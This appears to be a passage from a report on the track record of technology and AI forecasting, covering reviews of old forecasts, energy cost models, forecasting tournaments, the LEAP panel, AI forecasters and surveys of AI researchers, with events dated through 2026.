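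Muehlhauser hoped such reviews would show how far to trust long-range forecasts, but decided that he could learn little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that does well only on IQ tests. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration, and few had much reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts.

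He also points out that most reviews have no baseline. Anyone can get a high score by predicting things that are nearly certain, so 76% means little unless we know how well an uninformed person would have done. As a rough check on the mental health study, someone who tossed a coin for each of the 18 scenarios would get 13 or more right about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something. But an educated person who had never studied mental health care might also have got 13.

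Muehlhauser commissioned a follow-up to the 2013 review that covered only long-range forecasts. The same team carried it out, and it had several of the same problems.

### Comparing methods across the reviews

These percentages describe forecasts in general, so they don't show whether an explicit method does better than an expert's judgement. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of each forecast and found that only two, the method and how far ahead the forecast looked, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were the most accurate, but expert forecasts had the largest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

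That fits the nuclear case, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because forecasters used the methods on different questions. They extend a trend when they have years of data and consult experts when they don't, so the quantitative forecasts may have concerned steadier technologies whose dates were easier to predict.

The most cited review of AI forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They had a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Most of the dates were still in the future, so he and Sotala couldn't score them for accuracy and looked at how they were distributed instead. They reported that experts often disagreed by fifty years, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts,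 and that both looked like the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column of their own spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. They agreed with her. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", meaning an expert's unexplained judgement or a non-expert's appeal to an expert's judgement. Several people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, therefore appeared in both groups.

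Armstrong and Sotala in effect compared predictions that relied on expert judgement with predictions that gave other grounds, and found little difference. This seems to bear directly on whether argued forecasts differ from intuitive ones, but AI Impacts warns against reading much into it in *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, because the same person often mentions reasons on one occasion and leaves them out on another. Kurzweil, for example, would give much the same date whether or not he mentioned computer hardware.

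Armstrong later sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them, and the groups did differ.

| Who made the prediction | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These differences don't show which group knew more. People who expect AGI soon are probably more likely to choose it as their field, and each group is small.

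The other well-known finding, that forecasters tend to put AI about twenty years away, mostly holds after the correction. In the original count, 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. A common explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important and far enough away that nobody will hold her to the prediction. The data didn't support a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

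Unbiased forecasters could also have produced the cluster at twenty years. If AI had a steady 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, the median arrival date would always be twenty years away, and a reasonable forecaster could have said "twenty years" in 1955, 1975 and 1995. Sixty years would pass without AI about one time in eight, which is unlikely but plausible. A stronger objection is that most of these forecasters seem to have kept predicting AI about twenty years away while the evidence changed. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that older and newer predictions have fairly similar distributions, and treats this as weak evidence that forecasters weren't responding to what they learned.

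Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded in a follow-up paper, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, that models are better than expert judgement. They based this on case studies of well-known predictions, so their sample has the same selection problem as any list of famous forecasts.

### Experts against trends in energy costs

A fair test would put the same questions to experts and to an explicit method, then compare their forecasts with the outcomes. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They took six energy technologies for which researchers had already collected experts' cost forecasts, produced forecasts for the same technologies from past data, and compared both with actual costs in 2019.

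The experts had taken part in *expert elicitation*, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of possible values with probabilities attached. For example, a specialist might name a cost and give a 5% chance that the actual cost will be lower. The experts could use anything they knew, including unpublished laboratory results.

The models used much less. Two simple rules lay behind the four that Meng and colleagues tested. *Wright's law* relates cost to experience:

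cost = a × (total units ever produced)⁻ᵇ

Here a and b are constants estimated from past data. Under this rule, cost falls by the same percentage each time total production doubles. If that percentage is 20%, something that costs $100 now will cost $80 after one doubling and about $51 after three. Under the general form of *Moore's law*, cost falls by the same percentage each year. At 10% a year, $100 becomes about $35 after ten years. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* and found that Wright's law forecast best.

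Meng and colleagues had the models forecast 2019 using only the data available in an earlier year. The longest forecasts spanned ten years.

The models predicted costs better than the experts did. Each forecast gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and a well-calibrated forecaster's ranges should contain the true cost 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle estimates were closer to the true cost for five of the six technologies.

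Both methods expected too little progress. For five of the six technologies, their middle estimates were higher than the actual 2019 cost.

Part of the experts' problem was that their ranges were too narrow. When Meng and colleagues also collected forecasts of costs in 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, report the same weakness more widely, with true values too often falling outside the ranges that experts gave. A model can capture the true value more often just by giving wider ranges, but that doesn't explain why the models' middle estimates were also closer. The experts knew the public cost data and more, yet they would have done better on average by simply extending the past trend.

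The researchers are cautious about their results. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account from one of the institutes involved, stresses that the comparison covered few technologies and that some expert ranges contained the true cost. It also covered less than about a decade of history. In *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) still describe this and similar comparisons as initial and call for a larger dataset.

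An explicit model isn't enough to beat the experts, either. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), which Rupert Way also worked on, examines the large energy-economy models that governments use to plan climate policy. On average, these models projected that solar power would get 2.6% cheaper each year, but it actually got about 15% cheaper. Over ten years, the first rate takes a $100 panel to $77 and the second to $20. The 2.6% figure was wrong even though anyone could have inspected it. Meng and colleagues' models did well because they took their rate of progress from past data, whereas a modeller who chooses a rate by judgement can make the same mistake as an expert who gives the answer directly.

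### Whether forecasters generally expect too little progress

It is tempting to conclude from the energy results that people underestimate technology in general, and that forecasts of AGI are therefore too late.

Trancik and colleagues discuss a possible cause, the *pessimism hypothesis*. Specialists work on the obstacles in their field every day, so they may overrate those obstacles or overlook ways around them, and people in general may be bad at imagining how small improvements accumulate. But the trend models in the energy study, which don't have these human biases, erred in the same direction. Meng and colleagues think it more likely that the forecasts missed because the whole energy sector changed, as governments supported clean technologies and markets for them grew.

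If so, the six results aren't independent, because the same policies affected several of the technologies at once. Even if the results were independent and each forecast was equally likely to be too high or too low, five or more of the six would be too high about 11% of the time. Trancik and colleagues add that forecasters have overestimated some technologies, including nuclear power and the burning of plant matter with carbon capture. Fye and colleagues, whose sample was much more varied, found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Someone who moves an AGI forecast earlier because solar panels got cheap faster than expected is generalising from a single sector in an unusual decade.

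### What carries over to a technology with no cost curve

The trend models beat the experts at forecasting the price of things that people were already making and selling. Nobody could have used Wright's law to forecast chain reactions in 1938, because nobody had produced one yet. It can't be applied to AGI for the same reason. Forecasters have a trend in computing power, but the energy study didn't test judgements about how much computing power AGI requires.

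Choosing a model also becomes harder as data get scarcer. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, finds that several defensible ways of applying Wright's law give materially different forecasts even with the same rate of learning. For example, one forecaster might assume that manufacturers everywhere learn from one another, while another assumes that they learn only from others in their region. Hydrogen equipment at least has some cost data for comparing these assumptions.

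Energy researchers have partly solved the problem of forecasting costs for new technologies by asking experts to describe a technology rather than predict its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised, which experts can judge reliably. They then used data on older technologies to convert those ratings into a likely rate of cost reduction. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

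Experts could provide the ratings this method needs for AGI. An AI researcher can say which tasks current systems fail at, and whether those failures have been shrinking with each new model, with more authority than she can name the year AGI will arrive. But Sievert and colleagues used records of many earlier energy technologies to turn ratings into numbers, and there are no earlier AGIs to provide such records. Some AI forecasts have reached their target dates since 2025, but they concern milestones nearer than AGI.

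How well a trend predicts AGI also depends on what kind of work remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady effort and money, from "insight", progress that requires a new idea. People predict grind fairly well, and the falling cost of solar panels is probably a good example. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Their own example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem from 1859. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem, and that any such prediction would need a much wider range of dates than a prediction about grind.

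Nuclear power needed a scientific insight before engineers could work steadily towards it. Before fission was discovered, a reasonable forecast would have been a very wide range of dates, including the possibility that nuclear power would never arrive. By the summer of 1939, physicists knew that uranium could undergo fission and roughly how many neutrons this released, so they could start to estimate how much uranium and graphite a reactor would need. A forecaster who extends AI trends to a date for AGI assumes that AI has already passed the equivalent point. She may be right, but she needs a separate argument, because the trend would look the same whether or not AI had passed it.

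## Forecasting tournaments and how they did on AI

Forecasting tournaments have produced some of the few AI forecasts that anyone can now score properly. They also compare skilled general forecasters with AI experts on the same questions at the same time.

### What a tournament measures

In a tournament, many people give probabilities for the same list of events. The organisers decide beforehand what will count as a yes and by what date, then score everyone on the outcomes, usually with the Brier score. Nobody can drop a bad forecast or argue later about what a vague one meant. Organisers also compare forecasters with one another and with simple rules, such as predicting that nothing will change. Most reviews of old technology forecasts lack such a baseline.

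Most superforecasters earned the name in the tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011. They finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one of the tournament years, while others qualified through a public forecasting site, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Luck can put someone in the top 2% of a contest, but superforecasters kept doing well in later years. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

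Superforecasters therefore have a track record on questions that resolve within about a year. In a 2015 passage that Sempere quotes, Philip Tetlock, who helped lead the research, wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the "excruciatingly obvious" and occasional lucky hits.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Tetlock had collected much longer forecasts himself, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers that 13 people gave in 1988 and 34 gave in 1997. Both groups estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular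 borders would change or regions would secede.

The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions. The five nuclear questions were one about India and two each about Pakistan and North Korea, which both groups had considered.

Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On borders the two groups did about equally well, with specialists scoring 0.097 and the others 0.092. As forecasts looked further ahead, errors grew about two and a half times as fast on the border questions as on the nuclear ones.

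The nuclear specialists' 25-year forecasts also did better than simple rules. Answering 0% every time would have scored about 0.12. A forecaster who knew in advance that 12% of the answers would be yes, and gave 12% for every country, would have scored about 0.105. Sempere reports that the experts scored 0.07.

This is the best evidence that anyone can forecast 25 years ahead, but there isn't much of it. Only 4 of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear specialists. They all answered in steps of ten percentage points, so they had to round small risks to 0% or 10%, and 65% of the answers were 0%. The result also depends on how a few events turned out. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired the bomb, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had happened.

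The nuclear questions also had more precedent than AGI does. By 1988, nuclear weapons had existed for over forty years, several countries had built them, and specialists knew which others had active programmes. The specialists succeeded at predicting who would acquire a known technology next. That task fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions better than forecasting a first invention does, because there were useful cues and earlier cases to learn them from.

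### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months going through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They earned rewards for accuracy and for written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

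By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Four of the questions concerned tests of AI: competition mathematics (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), comprehension of long texts (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. The table lists the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

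| Test of AI | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. Both overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million.

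The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on green technology. The experts may have done better on AI because they understand their field better, but given the green technology results, it looks at least as likely that experts are more optimistic about technology and that optimism happened to be right about AI.

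Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

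However, individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that kept moving as before, which favored the simple rules. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did no better than extending the trend. A median cancels errors that differ from person to person, but it can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

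The institute had also hoped to use these scores to judge forecasts that nobody can check yet. If the most accurate participants had been noticeably more or less worried about catastrophes by 2100, that would have been a reason to lean towards their view. But every correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of long-run risk was close to zero. The participants' scores were close together, so chance probably determined much of their ranking, which makes it weak evidence about who is right about 2100. The lack of correlation therefore doesn't show that the worried and the unworried are equally likely to be right.

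### Looking for a question that would settle it

The institute then ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project, reported in 2024, had 22 participants. The worried group, all experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for *cruxes*, which here meant questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

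Such questions are hard to find because a sceptic must think that almost any evidence that could change her mind is very unlikely to appear. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.12% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and a 5% chance that it will pass some alarming test by 2030. She can't consistently believe that "AI passes the test and later causes a catastrophe" is more likely than "AI causes a catastrophe". If AI passes, her new probability of catastrophe can therefore be at most 0.12/5, or 2.4%. To reach 20%, she would have to see something she had considered at most 0.6% likely.

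This calculation leaves out the possibility that a big enough surprise would also convince her that her whole picture was wrong. Sempere suspects that forecasters often haven't thought of the correct hypothesis about AI.

In a long debate in late 2021, Yudkowsky had looked for a similar test with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expected smoother progress. Sempere was disappointed that these discussions didn't lead to a string of $100,000 bets. The two men did find one clear disagreement, over whether an AI would reach gold level at the Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%.

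Yudkowsky won, but the result is only modest evidence for his wider views. He had given gold about twice the probability Christiano had, so someone evenly split between them beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. Both men had thought gold unlikely, but they had given it a much higher probability than the superforecasters did a year later with more information.

### How the LEAP forecasts have done so far

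Since June 2025 the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the AGI and technology-scale forecasts earlier in this report. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of leading AI companies and policy specialists. They answer new questions every month, as do 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public. The experts disagree widely. About half of the spread in their forecasts comes from differences between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

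LEAP forecasts of AI's abilities have mostly been too low so far. The table gives the median expert's forecast for three measures. The last is a *time horizon*, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
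| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The programming result from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* is less dramatic than it looks. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems. The new model solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems.

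Early scoring also makes forecasters look more pessimistic about progress than they were. If someone forecasts that a score will reach 75% by 2030, a result above 75% in 2026 would prove the forecast too low, but nobody can prove it too high until 2030. Until then, the known mistakes will include too many underestimates.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, checked his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He ranks superforecasters and the public as the most pessimistic about AI progress over the previous 18 months, while AI experts were closer but still underestimated it. He had expected more progress than most of the panel, and three of his formal forecasts were within the ranges he gave or on course to be. His two misses were both much too low. For example, he had predicted 32%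 on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40% a year earlier.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. He also misread low scores, which often double each year on a new test, though it's natural to expect them to keep rising by the same number of points. A score that rises from 2% to 4% in one year reaches 32% after three more years if it keeps doubling, but only 10% if it gains two points a year.

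### Six forecasts of one event

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, the Millennium Prize problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, and several groups had forecast when AI would solve another.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium problem | Median about 2054 |
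| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially helps | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster, 2025 | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Benjamin Todd | AI solves a Millennium problem | 7% by the end of 2027 |
| 17 people on the forecasting site Metaculus, June 2026 | AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes it | Median December 2035 |
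| Leading human and AI forecasters, summer 2026 | AI solves one in 2026 | 5% |

Todd reports the first figure, which comes from a survey with design problems. The Metaculus figure comes from the question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), and the 5% comes from Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settles one of the problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the company started the first ones. Another model took 17 more hours to write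 and verify a version in Lean, a language in which computers can check each step.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used this problem as their example of an insight whose timing is hard to predict. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day and wrote that they had "full confidence" in it. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in about 2035, according to a remark in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

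AI solved two Millennium problems in a year for which leading forecasters gave it a 5% chance of solving any. Yet some of the low forecasts in the table may earn good scores because of how LEAP defined "solved". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that the Clay institute must accept the solution, and that its rules require at least two years to pass after publication. This is the main reason he gave only 2% for 2027. A proof from September 2026 can't count before September 2028, so his 2% will probably be an excellent forecast.

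The 2030 forecasts could also turn out to be right on a technicality. Mayland notes that seven years passed between the publication of the one earlier solution and the institute's announcement that it met the conditions for the prize. The institute also hasn't decided what to do about AI. Its president told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

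It is therefore hard to say how badly each forecaster did. Todd calls his 7% "woefully off", so he evidently meant it as a judgement about AI and mathematics. A LEAP expert who gave 20% by 2030 may have thought an AI proof was fairly likely but expected official acceptance to be slow. The researchers' date of 2054 is the clearest miss, because a delay in awarding a prize could not account for 28 years.

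The LEAP medians were at least consistent with each other. Tetlock and colleagues explain that an event with probability f in each period has a 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ chance of happening at least once in T periods. A 1% yearly risk becomes 63% over a century, though many people would answer 1% or 100%. The LEAP experts gave about 20% for the five years to 2030. At the same rate, the chance over the fifteen years to 2040 would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. They said 60%, so they expected AI to get somewhat better at mathematics after 2030. AI nevertheless produced a proof within a year.

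Mayland's much higher 40% for 2030 was based mostly on Demis Hassabis's suggestion in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Hassabis was an interested party, so Mayland had to decide whether this was hype, and took it fairly seriously. The first AI solution came about twenty months after Hassabis spoke, though from a rival company.

### Two explanations for the misses

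In November 2026, Alexander discussed two ways to explain why good forecasters keep underestimating AI.

One explanation is that the forecasters made a single mistake. AI's abilities tend to rise together, so if progress is faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and long tasks will all be too low at once. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster is wrong on 5% of the forecasts she makes with 95% confidence, and in this case those errors happen together. On this view, forecasters needn't change their methods, and their future errors may well be overestimates.

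A standard formula shows how much correlation matters. If n errors are equally large on average and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is as informative as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent errors. Assume, for illustration, 20 questions about AI with a correlation of 0.8. The result is 20/(1 + 19 × 0.8) = 20/16.2, or about 1.2. Twenty misses would then count for little more than one. A correlation of 0.5 gives 1.9 and one of 0.2 gives 4.2. At 0.8, even an unlimited number of questions would be worth only 1.25 independent ones.

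The same problem affects the comparison between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. The experts gave each of the four AI results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but the evidence is closer to 3 to 1 if the four tests measured the same thing.

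Alexander's other explanation is that AI is an unusual field. Good forecasters usually start with a base rate and adjust it a little for the specific case. People who reason from one big idea usually do worse, and Sempere quotes a review of futurists' records by the programmer Dan Luu, who found that they generally predicted poorly whether or not the idea was correct. In AI, however, reasoning from one big idea may have worked. Researchers have found *scaling laws*, regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, and people who trusted these laws expected rapid progress.

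The timing of the misses is evidence against a single mistake. A shared surprise in 2022 would explain why so many forecasts from that year were too low, but forecasters learned about that surprise, and many of their 2025 forecasts were too low again. Progress had nearly overtaken the spring 2026 forecast of time horizons before the survey closed. If each round of forecasts were equally likely to be too low or too high, three low rounds in a row would happen one time in eight. This is suggestive, but the rounds may not be independent, because the faster trend that began in 2024 was one change, and Todd was still unsure about it a year later.

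Todd's mistake was to pull a recent AI trend back towards a slower, older one. He could have avoided it by simply extending the recent trend, which takes no argument from first principles, so his mistake may not show that first principles beat base rates. In the 2022 tournament, extending the trend did at least as well as the forecasters, although that result covers all 38 questions, not just those about AI.

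People with strong views about AI also made mistakes. Todd finds that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, predicted advances earlier than they happened. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. On the price of hydrogen, the tournament's experts were further off than the superforecasters, though they presumably had reasons to expect it to be cheap.

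The record is therefore a reason to adjust superforecasters' estimates of AI's near-term abilities towards faster progress. It is a much weaker reason to adjust their estimates of AI's economic effects, or to trust everyone who argues from a big idea. If progress slowed and the optimists noticed in time, that would be evidence that they had more insight and not just the right bias.

### AI systems as forecasters

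AI systems now forecast too. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several of these systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that benchmark. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth.

The comparison has weak points. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and has extrapolated since. The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that many questions meant to require judgement can be answered from sports or climate records. It adds that nobody has checked whether the best systems do much more than combine market prices. But Metaculus found a similar result when it compared AI systems with ten professional forecasters in spring 2026. The professionals had led by a wide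 margin a year earlier, but now their lead was so small that it could easily be chance.

Parity does show that people don't need a lifetime's intuition to forecast short-run events well. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, argues that human forecasters often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take the author a week, so it can base almost every part of a forecast on explicit past frequencies.

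It is still unclear whether anyone can forecast AGI. Alexander writes that forecasting AIs, like the best human forecasters, have underestimated AI progress, and that nobody knows how well they do on long-range questions. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he describes asking two of them how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, with verification of data centre activity. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%, and he thought the question was probably too unusual for them.

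AI systems may eventually make long-range forecasting easier to test. Developers can already give a system only the information available on some past date, ask it about events that have since happened, and repeat the test with different instructions. In principle, a system with no information from after 1990 could make thousands of 25-year forecasts, and researchers could score them the same day. They would have to be sure that no later information had leaked in, and the test would still cover only technologies that had already arrived or failed to arrive.

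## Surveys of AI researchers as evidence

The long-range AI forecasts that reach the news usually come from surveys of AI researchers. Respondents do not have to explain their numbers, so the headline result is a combination of their intuitions. A survey can show fairly directly what researchers believe, but it is evidence about AI itself only if those beliefs depend on the facts and combining them removes enough of the error.

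### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the longest series of such surveys, four times since 2016. In the first two rounds, it invited people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. For the latest round, in December 2024, it wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

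The table gives the year in which the researchers' combined forecast reaches 50% for each of the survey's two main milestones, machines that can do every task and machines that can do every occupation.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | More than 60 years later |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
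| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The survey also asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Portfolio reports that the median answer doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few change their minds. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of the 1,489 answers were 10% or higher. If a couple of dozen more people had answered below 10%, the median would have been below 10% too.

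### How the answers become one date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI Impacts combines researchers' forecasts. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to the three points, producing a smooth curve that starts at zero today and rises towards 100%. It then averages all the curves, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%.

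The date when the average probability reaches 50% can differ from the date a typical researcher would give. Suppose three researchers put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the reported date is 2047, although two of the three think the milestone will probably come later.

The choice of curve also affects the most distant dates. AI Impacts usually asks half of the researchers for forecasts 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In 2023 the combined forecast put the automation of every occupation 93 years away. For that half of the sample, the forecast beyond 50 years came from the shape of the curve rather than their answers.

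### Small changes in wording, large changes in dates

AI Impacts asks half of its sample how likely an event is to happen by each of several given years, which it calls the fixed-years form. It asks the other half for the years by which they expect the event to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, which is the fixed-probabilities form. A researcher with a settled view should produce much the same curve in either form. AI Impacts assigns the forms at random, so the two halves should hold similar views on average.

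In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities form of the question and 34 years away in the fixed-years form. The fixed-years form had also produced later dates in earlier rounds. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate and weights them equally, so its published date of 2047 combines dates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

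The gap between the two milestones is even larger. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about occupations, and the two groups' dates were 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so no individual researcher necessarily gave contradictory answers. But the two groups would probably have given similar dates in answer to the same question, so the difference must come mostly from the questions.

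Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption appears only in the question about tasks. Before the question about all occupations, researchers consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated. The occupations they named most often were in computing and mathematics, which includes their own. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Some researchers may also have been predicting when employers would use the machines, although the question is only about when the machines would be feasible.

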